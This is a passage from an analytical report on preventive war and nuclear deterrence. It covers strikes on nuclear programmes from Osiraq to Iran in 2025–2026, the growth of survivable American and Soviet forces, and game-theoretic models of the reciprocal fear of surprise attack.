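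The United States of the late 1940s looks most like the third row of the table. The Soviet bomb was going to change the balance a great deal, but the war to prevent it would have been another world war. During the monopoly, at least, a self-interested government had good reason to wait, because that war would have been too destructive. This weakens Field's argument that rational, self-interested players would have attacked, as von Neumann said, and that theories built on such players therefore cannot explain why nuclear rivals left each other alone. The dreadnought race was closer to the second row, because Britain could keep *x* small by ordering more ships.

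Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because it may then avoid an attack. In older European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. A state with a nuclear programme could do the equivalent by closing a plant or handing over its uranium. Its rival would not have to trust a promise of restraint, because the rising state would have less strength to use.

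### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Between 1941 and about 2012, states attacked the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Most attacks came during wars already under way. The Allies, for example, repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied heavy water to the German programme, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station in the 1980s.

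Decisions about five programmes are more useful here, because preventing a future bomb was at least a major reason for considering an attack.

| Programme | Decision | Power to retaliate | Intelligence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States held back | A large army near American allies | Main sites known, but analysts expected the wrong bomb material | First test in October 1964 |
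| North Korea, 1994 | The United States held back | Artillery within range of Seoul | Main site known, amount of plutonium uncertain | A freeze by agreement, then a test in 2006 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel attacked | Small, since Iraq was fighting Iran | One reactor at a known site | Reactor destroyed, secret weapons programme begun |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel attacked | Missiles, which Syria did not use | One reactor, found before it started running | Reactor wrecked, no known attempt to rebuild |
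| Iran, from 2025 | Israel and the United States attacked | Missiles, drones and control of a vital strait | Many known sites, one plant never located | Known enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged, uranium unaccounted for |

John F. Kennedy considered using tactical nuclear weapons on China's nuclear plants and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, was ready to risk a war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann attributes American restraint in both cases partly to the military losses officials expected. An ally would have borne much of the damage, as Western Europe would have in the 1940s. This was especially true in Korea, where Seoul lies close to the border.

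Restraint in the North Korean case depended partly on an agreement. The Agreed Framework of 1994 was a version of Fearon's solution, since North Korea froze the plants that were making it stronger. The deal ended the crisis but collapsed within a decade, and North Korea then built the bomb.

Israel's two raids were much easier. Both Iraq and Syria had put the essential part of their programme in one place, above ground, and neither was close to having a weapon. Before its 2007 raid, Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush thought the air force could do it easily but refused, expecting "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. When Israel bombed the reactor itself, few leaders condemned the raid.

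Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor (also spelled Osirak) destroyed its target and killed 11 people. Judging its success requires estimating what Iraq would have done otherwise. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the job easier. *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on several new Iraqi sources, argues that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route but also set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. The raid seems a poor model for other cases because it did much to provoke the weapons effort that it then delayed.

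In the model above, the winner of a war takes everything and the rivalry ends, but an air raid leaves the target's government, scientists and grievances in place. The attacker gains time, then faces much the same choice against a rival with stronger reasons to want a bomb. A raid is therefore worth much less than *p* − *c*, unless the target gives up, as Syria seems to have done.

### Does retaliation deter such attacks?

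Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical study *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers all known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack when they believed that the target might use nuclear weapons or behave more aggressively once it had them. The study did not find support for the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers, although the cases of China and North Korea suggest that a target can protect its programme by threatening enough damage.

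Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) drew on the same research in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They added that a history of violent conflict was typically necessary for an attack, and that states were much more likely to consider attacking dictatorships than democracies. They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria.

With so few attacks, only two of them in peacetime, the statistics cannot settle much. They may also hide the effect of threatened retaliation, because the countries best able to hit back are often the ones whose bomb would be most frightening. Fear of the future bomb would encourage an attack while fear of retaliation would discourage it, and the two could cancel out in the data. Individual decisions do show caution. In the 1980s, the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant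 at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation.

The study does fit one feature of the record well. The United States and Israel eventually attacked Iran even though they knew it could hit back.

### Iran since 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. That was no longer true by 2025, because the two countries had exchanged strikes in April and October 2024. They also predicted that an attack would achieve little, because Iran had spread its programme over several sites, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild what it lost.

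Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the remaining plant, at Isfahan, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 12 June, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

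The agency also could not account for Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium, which International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026) puts at 441 kilograms. Much of the concern is about uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs fairly little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. In August, experts cited in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) thought Iran might still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it were processed further.

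The ceasefire of June 2025 lasted eight months. President Donald Trump had declared the Iranian programme "obliterated", but in February 2026 he said that Iran had restarted it. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records the course of the war that followed:

- Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, and in early March one of its naval commanders declared the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil, to be under its full control.
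- On 21 March the United States and Israel struck the enrichment site at Natanz.
- A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June opened 60 days of talks. Heavy fighting resumed in July, and the deadline passed on 17 August without a settlement.

This second war was only partly preventive, because the American government's stated aims also included changing Iran's regime and responding to the killing of protesters there. We therefore cannot infer from it how much military action the fear of an Iranian bomb alone would have justified.

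The Iran war shows that the threat of retaliation can fail to deter an attack even when the retaliation does serious damage. Fuhrmann had warned years earlier that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, so the danger was known. By November 2026, the US Department of Defense put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion, and the fighting had caused a global fuel crisis. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that the war was also draining American military stocks while the nuclear question remained unresolved. The attackers either underestimated these consequences or considered them bearable, as nuclear retaliation would not have been.

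Iran's programme is smaller than it was, but the attacks also made it much harder to monitor. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA urged it to take "incremental steps" towards letting them back, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Within a week the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding access too, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The lack of information makes it harder to choose targets for another attack, but it also makes it harder for Iran to prove that no attack is necessary.

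Iran could in principle adopt Fearon's solution by sending its uranium abroad, but Iranian officials have rejected this, International Business Times reports. They told the IAEA that they could not discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026). Iran also faces a commitment problem, because giving up the uranium would weaken it and nothing would then bind the United States and Israel to leave it alone. Iran would find it hard to believe a promise to do so, since they have already attacked twice.

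Attacks on the programmes of states that already have nuclear weapons have been rarer still. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War and missed. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not go ahead. A rising state is probably in the most danger shortly before it builds its first bomb. It may remain in danger for some years afterwards, while it has few weapons and an enemy can hope to find them all.

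## How survivable nuclear forces arose before any limits, 1954 to 1972

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons and bombers to carry them. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that deterrence was not automatic, because a surprise attack could leave the victim with very little to retaliate with. Many people had assumed that having the weapons and bombers was enough to prevent a war between the two countries.

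The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had 10,000 nuclear missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, Soviet aggression would be folly. Wohlstetter imagined those bombers at ten separate places, in shelters that a missile could destroy only by landing almost on top of them. The Russians could still fire a thousand missiles at each shelter, and he put a bomber's chance of surviving at about one in a million. Even missiles with only a 1.4 per cent chance each of destroying the shelter would give roughly that figure, since the bomber's chance of surviving all thousand would be 0.986¹⁰⁰⁰.

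### Six hurdles

Surviving the attack was only one of six hurdles Wohlstetter listed. A retaliating force also has to operate safely and affordably through years of peace. After an attack, someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The aircraft or missiles then have to reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy their targets even if the enemy has built shelters.

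A weapon must clear every hurdle, so the chances multiply. Suppose a bomber has a 0.8 chance at each of the five wartime hurdles. Its chance of destroying its target is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so 100 bombers would destroy about 33 targets on average. If the chance of surviving the first attack falls to 0.1 while the others stay the same, they would destroy about four. The last hurdle, destroying the target despite its shelters, could matter just as much. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. The same result would take about 60 weapons if the city had good blast shelters, and might take more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters.

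Bombers kept at a few known bases were vulnerable to attack. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared bases by their distance from Soviet targets, from their own supplies and from the places where an attack might start. Bases near the Soviet Union made it much cheaper to reach those targets, but they were the easiest to destroy. In 1958 Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power to these bases as to the United States, with more than twice the accuracy and very little warning. The US Air Force had already begun bringing its bombers home in the early 1950s, and it kept the overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

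That helped against Soviet bombers, which would have needed hours to reach the United States and might have shown up on radar, but it did much less against long-range missiles. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned that the protections planned for the 1950s would be entirely ineffective against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning. Spreading the bombers over more bases was also a poor defense, because by Wohlstetter's figures a single missile costing about $16 million could destroy a squadron costing half a billion dollars over five years. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would lose at least ten dollars' worth of bombers for every dollar the attacker spent.

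### What the United States built

One way to protect bombers from a surprise attack was to keep some of them in the air. Testimony to Congress in 1956 showed that American bombers flew about 4 per cent of the time, and some of that was without bombs, although many people in the 1950s believed that a third were always airborne and ready to fight. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, began regular airborne alerts in 1958, according to Air Force Magazine (2011). From November 1961, in Operation Chrome Dome, 12 B-52s a day flew armed missions lasting about 24 hours. The flights were expensive and dangerous, and they ended in 1968 after a B-52 carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. Many more bombers waited on the ground. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimate that about 30 per cent of the bomber force was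 on alert during the Cold War and could take off within about 15 minutes, roughly half the flight time of a Soviet long-range missile.

The air force also put missiles underground. Its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the Atlas, went on alert in October 1959, but it used liquid oxygen, which crews could not leave in the missile for long. The Minuteman used solid fuel and could stay in a concrete silo for years, ready to launch within minutes. The first Minuteman went on alert on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, and there were 1,000 by April 1967. The silos stood far enough apart that an attacker needed at least one warhead for each.

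The navy responded with Polaris, a solid-fuelled missile that a submarine could fire from under water. USS *George Washington* began the first patrol on 15 November 1960, carrying 16 of these missiles. By 1967 the navy had 41 such submarines, and about 60 per cent of the force was normally at sea. The Soviet Union could have sunk a Polaris submarine fairly easily if it had known where the submarine was.

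None of these systems was best at every hurdle. Wohlstetter had warned that submarines would be hard to communicate with and that Polaris and Minuteman carried small payloads. But the systems had different weaknesses, so a Soviet breakthrough against silos would not have made the submarines vulnerable. The United States also did not need Soviet consent or a matching Soviet effort to build them.

### How the Soviet Union followed

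The Soviet force was much easier to destroy in 1960. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) quotes the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall, who called Soviet bombers "sitting ducks" because none were on alert and crews needed six to eight hours just to load them. That summer the United States began photographing the whole Soviet Union from its Corona satellites. When the pictures showed that the Soviets had almost no operational missile force, President Kennedy ordered a plan for a first strike.

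For a few years, only one superpower had a force that could reliably survive an attack. American restraint must have had other causes too, such as the Soviet weapons aimed at Western Europe and the fear that a few bombs would reach American cities. Historians still disagree about how long this lasted. Long and Green cite some who date the end of American superiority to the early 1960s and one who doubts that the United States could ever have prevented retaliation after its nuclear monopoly ended.

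At first, the Soviet Union made its missile force more survivable mainly by building more missiles. In 1965, according to Norris and Cochran, it had 220 ICBMs of its two main early types, 142 of them at unprotected sites. By October 1972, American intelligence counted 1,527 ICBM launchers. Most of the newer missiles were in silos, but the silos were weak. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) uses Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War to show that the silos for the main missiles of the 1960s could withstand only about 30 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. The best silos of the late 1970s could withstand 1,500.

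The size of the Soviet missile force still gave it considerable protection. At the end of 1970 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs, nearly all with a single warhead, while the Soviet Union had 1,254 ICBMs of newer types, in addition to its older ones. Even if every American ICBM had destroyed one of the newer missiles, 200 of them would have remained. The United States would have had to attack those with submarine missiles or with bombers that took hours to arrive, and by 1970 Soviet crews could launch within minutes in a crisis.

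In the late 1960s Soviet leaders argued over whether to keep this vulnerable force, which was of little use except for striking first, or pay for one that could retaliate. The argument was so bitter that it became known as the "small civil war". They chose to put new missiles in hardened silos. Podvig finds that they picked three different missiles in large part to satisfy rival design bureaus and limit the cost of converting silos. The United States also benefited, though the leaders were not trying to reassure Washington, because a government that expects its missiles to survive has less reason to fire them on an uncertain warning.

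The first Soviet submarines comparable to the American Polaris submarines, which NATO called the Yankee class, began patrolling the Atlantic in 1969 and the Pacific in 1971. The Naval Submarine League reports that each carried 16 missiles with a range of about 1,300 nautical miles. The Soviet navy kept far fewer submarines at sea than the Americans did. The U.S. Naval Institute reports about three Yankees on patrol in the Atlantic at a time, which makes 48 missiles.

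### How many weapons would survive

Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker sends two warheads at each. If each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the silo, the silo survives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The attacker uses 2,000 warheads and leaves 40 missiles. If the country also has ten submarines at sea with 16 missiles each, and the attacker cannot find them, another 160 survive.

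The table shows how the result changes with the quality and size of the attack.

| Attack on each silo | Silo missiles left | Total with 160 at sea |
|---|---|---|
| Two warheads, 0.55 chance each | 203 | 363 |
| Two warheads, 0.8 chance each | 40 | 200 |
| Two warheads, 0.9 chance each | 10 | 170 |
| Three warheads, 0.8 chance each | 8 | 168 |

Better missiles can destroy nearly all the silos, but they cannot bring the total below 160. To get below that number, the attacker has to find submarines, which is a different technical problem.

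The real American force at sea was larger than this. About 25 of the 41 submarines, or 60 per cent, were at sea, carrying 400 missiles. That number happens to match McNamara's figure for devastating the Soviet Union, although Polaris warheads were smaller than the ones he had in mind and not all would have reached their targets.

The calculation also treats each warhead's success as independent, but a guidance fault or a map error might make hundreds of warheads miss together. No government could rehearse such an attack, and the rival might launch its missiles before the warheads arrived. An attacker could therefore not count on leaving only 40 missiles in the silos. The chance of disarming the rival, *s* in the first model, was very low.

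### Why a low limit can be dangerous

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, showed that having fewer missiles does not always make two hostile states safer.

He supposed that, to deter an attack, a state needs 100 missiles that would survive it, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker must destroy just over half of them, which takes a little more than 200 missiles. If it has 400, the attacker must destroy three-quarters of them, and so has to fire two missiles at each one.

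| Missiles on the defending side | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs | Attacker's missiles per defending missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 200 | 1 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 | 2 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 | 3 |

If both sides accept the same limit on missiles, a higher limit makes cheating less useful and gives the other side more time to respond. At 200 missiles each, a side that secretly builds a few more can come close to disarming the other. At 800 each, it would need 1,600 extra missiles to do the same, which would take years to build and be very hard to hide.

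A high limit has drawbacks, since a war could be far worse and more weapons mean more chances of an accident. Schelling's result also depends on how the missiles are based. If each side had 100 missiles that the other could never find, neither would need more. His argument is mainly a warning against cutting numbers while the remaining weapons are easy to destroy.

It also assumes that each missile has one warhead. In August 1970 the United States put its first Minuteman III on alert, with up to three warheads that could each strike a different target. If each side has 800 missiles with three warheads apiece, each has 2,400 warheads, about as many as Schelling's attacker needs. With ten warheads per missile, 240 missiles would be enough. Having many missiles no longer makes either side safe, and whichever side fires first can destroy several enemy warheads with each one it uses.

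Multiple warheads made silos easier to attack, but they also made retaliation from the sea more destructive. If the 160 missiles that survive at sea carry ten warheads each, the country can retaliate with 1,600 weapons instead of 160. The United States began putting multiple-warhead missiles on submarines in March 1971.

### An arms race with few limits

The two governments had signed some agreements by then. In 1963 they set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit. These agreements may have made a crisis easier to handle, but they did not limit how many missiles, submarines and bombers either side could build.

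Crisis stability had improved enormously by the end of the 1960s, but arms-race stability had not. The Soviet Union kept building, and Norris and Cochran estimate that its strategic warheads rose from 386 in 1960 to 2,550 in 1972 and 11,540 in 1989.

"Arms race" describes American behaviour only imperfectly. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the main qualitative changes in American strategic forces had reduced the resources going into them, made them less vulnerable and brought them under firmer political control. The United States also stopped adding launchers. It had no more Minutemen or missile submarines in 1972 than in 1967, while the Soviet Union caught up and then overtook it in ICBMs. American leaders could accept this because extra Soviet missiles did not help the Soviet Union find American submarines. They turned to improving the missiles they had.

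Missile defences were the other threat to the balance. A defence that can stop 150 missiles is of little use against a first strike by 1,500. But if its owner strikes first and only 200 of the rival's missiles survive, the defence could stop three-quarters of them, which lowers *D*, the damage from retaliation. A government that sees its rival building a defence therefore has a reason to build more missiles, as McNamara had warned.

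In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two defended areas with no more than 100 interceptors each. The Interim Agreement froze ICBM launchers for five years at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, counting those under construction. It also limited submarine launchers, but not bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

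For the United States, the ICBM limit was the number it already had. The treaty on defences probably mattered more, because without it each side would have had to keep preparing for a defence that the other might build. Both agreements also barred the two countries from interfering with the satellites that checked compliance. These satellites were each side's main source of information about the other's forces, and until then each had tolerated the other's without any formal agreement. By 1972 each side already had more weapons than the other could expect to destroy, so the agreements made an existing balance easier to maintain.

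### The window of vulnerability

With no limit on missiles with multiple warheads, American analysts soon began to worry about their silos. The Soviet Union deployed its first such missiles in 1974. By the late 1970s, Americans commonly assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. Politicians and analysts warned of a "window of vulnerability" that would last until new American missiles arrived.

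Podvig shows that the threat was much smaller than this. American intelligence thought half the warheads from the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In Soviet tests the figure was about 400 metres, a large difference when the target is a concrete silo. Podvig estimates that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence believed it had a decade earlier.

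Even if the American estimates had been right, Soviet leaders would have had little reason to attack. The CIA estimated in 1980 that the other parts of the American force could still destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value. The fear still helped to justify a large and costly American build-up in the 1980s. As in the dreadnought race, one side could count its rival's weapons quite accurately but could not judge how good they were.

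### Were the hidden weapons really hidden?

Most analysts came to regard submarines and mobile missiles as practically impossible to destroy in a first strike. Long and Green argue that these analysts were too confident, at least about the Soviet ones.

Early Soviet missile submarines in the Atlantic had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. The US Navy had laid a network of underwater microphones called SOSUS, which used a deep layer of the ocean where sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss. SOSUS could roughly locate a Soviet submarine, and an American attack submarine would then find it and follow it quietly, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet submarines they were following.

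The Yankee submarines, which seemed to give the Soviet Union its own Polaris, may therefore have been the least secure part of its force. The Soviet navy responded with the Delta class, whose missiles had a range of about 4,300 nautical miles. These submarines could stay close to home, where Soviet ships could protect them and American microphones worked poorly. The US Navy still hunted them there, and Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled feeling "very comfortable" that it could do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

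The Soviet Union first put long-range missiles on road vehicles in 1985. That July, the American government ordered an urgent programme to find and attack such targets. According to an official history, the aim was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. Analysts intercepted radio signals and mapped where the vehicles went. Much about the results is still secret.

Long and Green show that American intelligence was better than most experts believed, but they take no position on whether a first strike would have succeeded at any particular time. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but predicts that critics will object to their frequent use of words such as "likely" and "could have". Those words matter most for mobile missiles, where the public evidence is thin. The evidence that the US Navy followed Soviet submarines around 1970 is much stronger.

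Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that greater accuracy has made hardened silos much less useful and that better sensors are making it harder to hide forces. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, reports their estimate that in 1985 about a quarter of American ICBM warheads and nearly all submarine-launched ones would have missed a hardened silo by too much to destroy it, and that none would today. Lieber and Press conclude that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent", which is close to what Wohlstetter argued in 1958.

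Lieber and Press make a strong case about accuracy but a weaker one about hiding. Ludvik points out that secrecy forced them to rely on Cold War data about submarines, and that their detailed study of mobile missiles concerns North Korea, which is far smaller than Russia or China. According to a letter the American Physical Society published in 2018, they also did not compare improvements in searching with improvements in hiding, such as electronic warfare against sensors. The Deltas are an example of what that comparison might find, since the Soviet navy responded to one successful search method within a few years.

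Another reply is that deterrence does not require a perfectly safe force. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023) describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker will not accept even a small chance of nuclear retaliation. Leitenberg (2026) argues that each superpower had long held so many weapons that no plausible losses would have stopped it from destroying the other's economy.

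This reply works well when the gain from a successful strike is limited. Suppose an attacker has a 0.9 chance of sinking each of ten submarines, which is better than anything the public evidence shows. Its chance of sinking all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. That is far below the threshold of 0.91 in this report's first example, so the attacker waits. But it is well above the threshold of 0.09 for a state that expects a decisive advantage, or expects its rival to get one. Such a state might attack even though it would probably not sink all ten.

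## Fear of surprise attack in models and laboratory experiments

The calculations so far have mostly set *q*, the chance that the rival is about to strike, at zero. When *q* is higher, a state may attack even though it would much prefer peace, because waiting is also risky. Its rival may reason the same way, and may guess that the first state is doing so. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, compared the problem to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

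### How much fear it takes

Two more numbers bring this into the basic model. Let *L* be a state's loss if the rival strikes while it waits, and *M* its loss if both strike at once. Waiting is then worth −*qL*, and striking is worth

(1 − *q*)[*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D*] − *qM*.

With *V* = 10 and *D* = 100 as before, suppose that *L* = 100 and *M* = 70. At *s* = 0.8, attacking a rival who would have waited is worth 8 − 20 = −12, while attacking one who was about to strike reduces the state's loss by 100 − 70 = 30. The state therefore strikes when 30*q* is greater than 12(1 − *q*), or when *q* exceeds 12/42, about 0.29. At *s* = 0.5, attacking a rival who would have waited is worth −45, so the state strikes only when *q* exceeds 45/75, or 0.60.

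A state therefore has to be about twice as frightened before it attacks if its rival's forces are harder to destroy. Making its own forces more survivable also raises the threshold, because it then gains less by striking first. If *L* fell to 80, striking first would save only 10, and at *s* = 0.5 the threshold would rise to 45/55, or about 0.82.

When the prize is very large, small changes in *s* shift these thresholds sharply. With *V* = 10, the threshold drops from 0.60 to 0.29 when *s* rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With *V* = 1,000, a rise in *s* from 0.05 to 0.08 produces the same drop.

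### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling asked whether two sides with only a slight temptation to attack could go to war because fear built up through each side's guesses about the other's guesses. In his first model, each side has a fixed probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know both probabilities. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a surprise attack is worth *h* to the attacker and −*h* to the victim, and simultaneous attack is worth 0. A side does better to wait as long as the other's fixed probability of attacking is below 1 − *h*.

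With *h* = 0.5, the limit is 0.5. If both sides have a 0.2 chance of attacking when they should not, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If one side's chance is 0.8, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first side foresees this and attacks too. Schelling found no gradual build-up between these two outcomes. When both chances are below the limit, each side can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so neither has anything to fear beyond the original chance of attack. Two governments can therefore tolerate some risk of madness or accident, provided they agree on roughly how large it is.

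The model also implies that a state can benefit from being worse at surprise attack. If it achieves surprise only with probability *Q*, the limit becomes 1 − *Qh*. With *h* = 0.9, a state that always achieves surprise will strike once its rival's figure passes 0.1, but one that achieves it half the time will wait until the figure passes 0.55, so the rival has less to fear from it.

Schelling derived the spiral from a second model, which added warning systems. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson 2019) recounts how the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, seized on a press report that American bombers on alert had already taken off because meteorites and birds had appeared on radar screens. Gromyko imagined two fleets of bombers meeting over the Arctic, each taking the other as proof that war had begun.

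A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake something harmless, such as a seagull, for one. Guarding against missed attacks makes false alarms more likely. A frightened government will act on weaker evidence, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and also acts on weaker evidence.

Whether the chances of a mistaken attack level off depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that when one side's chance rises by one point, the other's rises by half a point in response. An initial one-point rise on one side then adds half a point to the other's chance, which adds a quarter point to the first side's, and so on, until the first side's chance has risen by about 1.3 points in total. If each side responds with 0.9 of a point, the total is about 5.3 points. If each responds with a full point or more, the chances keep rising.

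Schelling had trained as an economist, and Wilson shows that he took this method from Keynesian models of national income. Wilson therefore argues that Schelling brought the idea of stability to the subject rather than deriving it from the logic of rational deterrence. This argument applies to the second model, where each side reacts to the other's current behaviour without thinking ahead, but the thresholds in the first model do not depend on that method.

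Both sides would usually be safer with less sensitive warning systems, but they could hardly enforce an agreement to have them. Sensitivity depends partly on how long officers will wait to be sure, which no inspector can see. Schelling thought the two sides might have to rely on visible changes instead, such as better warning equipment or forces poorly suited to surprise attack. The richer side might pay to improve the other's equipment.

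### When governments read the same situation differently

Schelling's first model assumes that both sides know the same facts. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) examines what happens when their knowledge differs slightly. In its model, two states choose in each period between peace and attack, and the first attack ends the peace for good. A state's predatory motive for attacking is what it would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, and its preemptive motive is what it would save by attacking a rival that is also attacking.

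With full information, peace can last as long as neither state has a predatory motive. More weapons on both sides make war worse even for the side that starts it, so they always help keep the peace.

Suppose that each government makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how much peace is worth. If the estimate is low enough, a government will attack whatever its rival does. A government with a slightly higher estimate would prefer peace, but it attacks as a precaution because its rival may have made an estimate that low. A government with a higher estimate still has to worry that its rival will attack as a precaution, and the same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates. It stops only at an estimate high enough to make waiting worthwhile even if the rival is as likely as not to attack.

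More accurate estimates do not remove the problem, because a government on the borderline will still think it about equally likely that its rival's estimate is above or below its own. For two equal states, peace must therefore be the better choice even at *q* = 0.5. In the example above, peace meets this condition at *s* = 0.5, where the threshold is 0.60, but not at *s* = 0.8, where it is 0.29. This requirement lowers the highest chance of a disarming strike at which peace can hold from 0.91 to about 0.64.

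This changes the effect of weapons, as some made-up losses for two equally armed states show:

| Weapons on each side | Loss from attacking a peaceful rival | Loss if both attack | Loss if attacked while waiting | Fear needed for war (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0.67 |
| More | 20 | 45 | 80 | 0.36 |
| Very many | 95 | 98 | 100 | 0.98 |

Every kind of war gets worse from one row to the next, so with full information each increase in weapons makes peace safer. But the step from few weapons to more hurts the victim of a surprise attack much more than it hurts the attacker. Striking first now saves 35 instead of 5, so the threshold drops below 0.5 and peace fails. With very many weapons, both sides lose nearly everything no matter who starts, so striking first gains little.

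Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this is why nuclear weapons helped prevent a direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic guns seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. Their argument about nuclear weapons assumes that in a big enough war it hardly matters who fires first. That is true of large arsenals that can survive a first strike, but not of the bombers parked in the open in the 1950s, which belong in the middle row.

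Unequal strength can also help preserve peace when information is incomplete, though with full information it is always harmful because the stronger side has more to gain from an attack. A much stronger state has little to fear from being attacked, and a much weaker one gains little by striking first, so both have less reason to strike preemptively. Peace holds between unequal states if the product of the two sides' losses from attacking a peaceful rival exceeds the product of the losses they avoid by striking first.

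In the table's middle row, the equal states fight because 20 × 20 = 400 is less than 35 × 35 = 1,225. Suppose instead that the stronger state would lose 10 by attacking needlessly and the weaker one 60, and that striking first would save each only 5. Peace then holds, because 10 × 60 = 600 is far more than 5 × 5 = 25. This works only if the weaker state can still make the stronger one lose by attacking. The American nuclear monopoly was roughly such a case, because the weaker Soviet Union had the Red Army.

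### Shields and alliances

In *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (2008), Chassang and Padró i Miquel apply the same model to a state that acquires a missile defence when its rival has none. With full information, the defence makes peace harder to keep because it weakens the rival's retaliation, as with the missile defences of the 1960s. When the two governments may read the situation differently, the defence also has a benefit, because its owner has less to fear from a surprise attack and so less reason to strike first.

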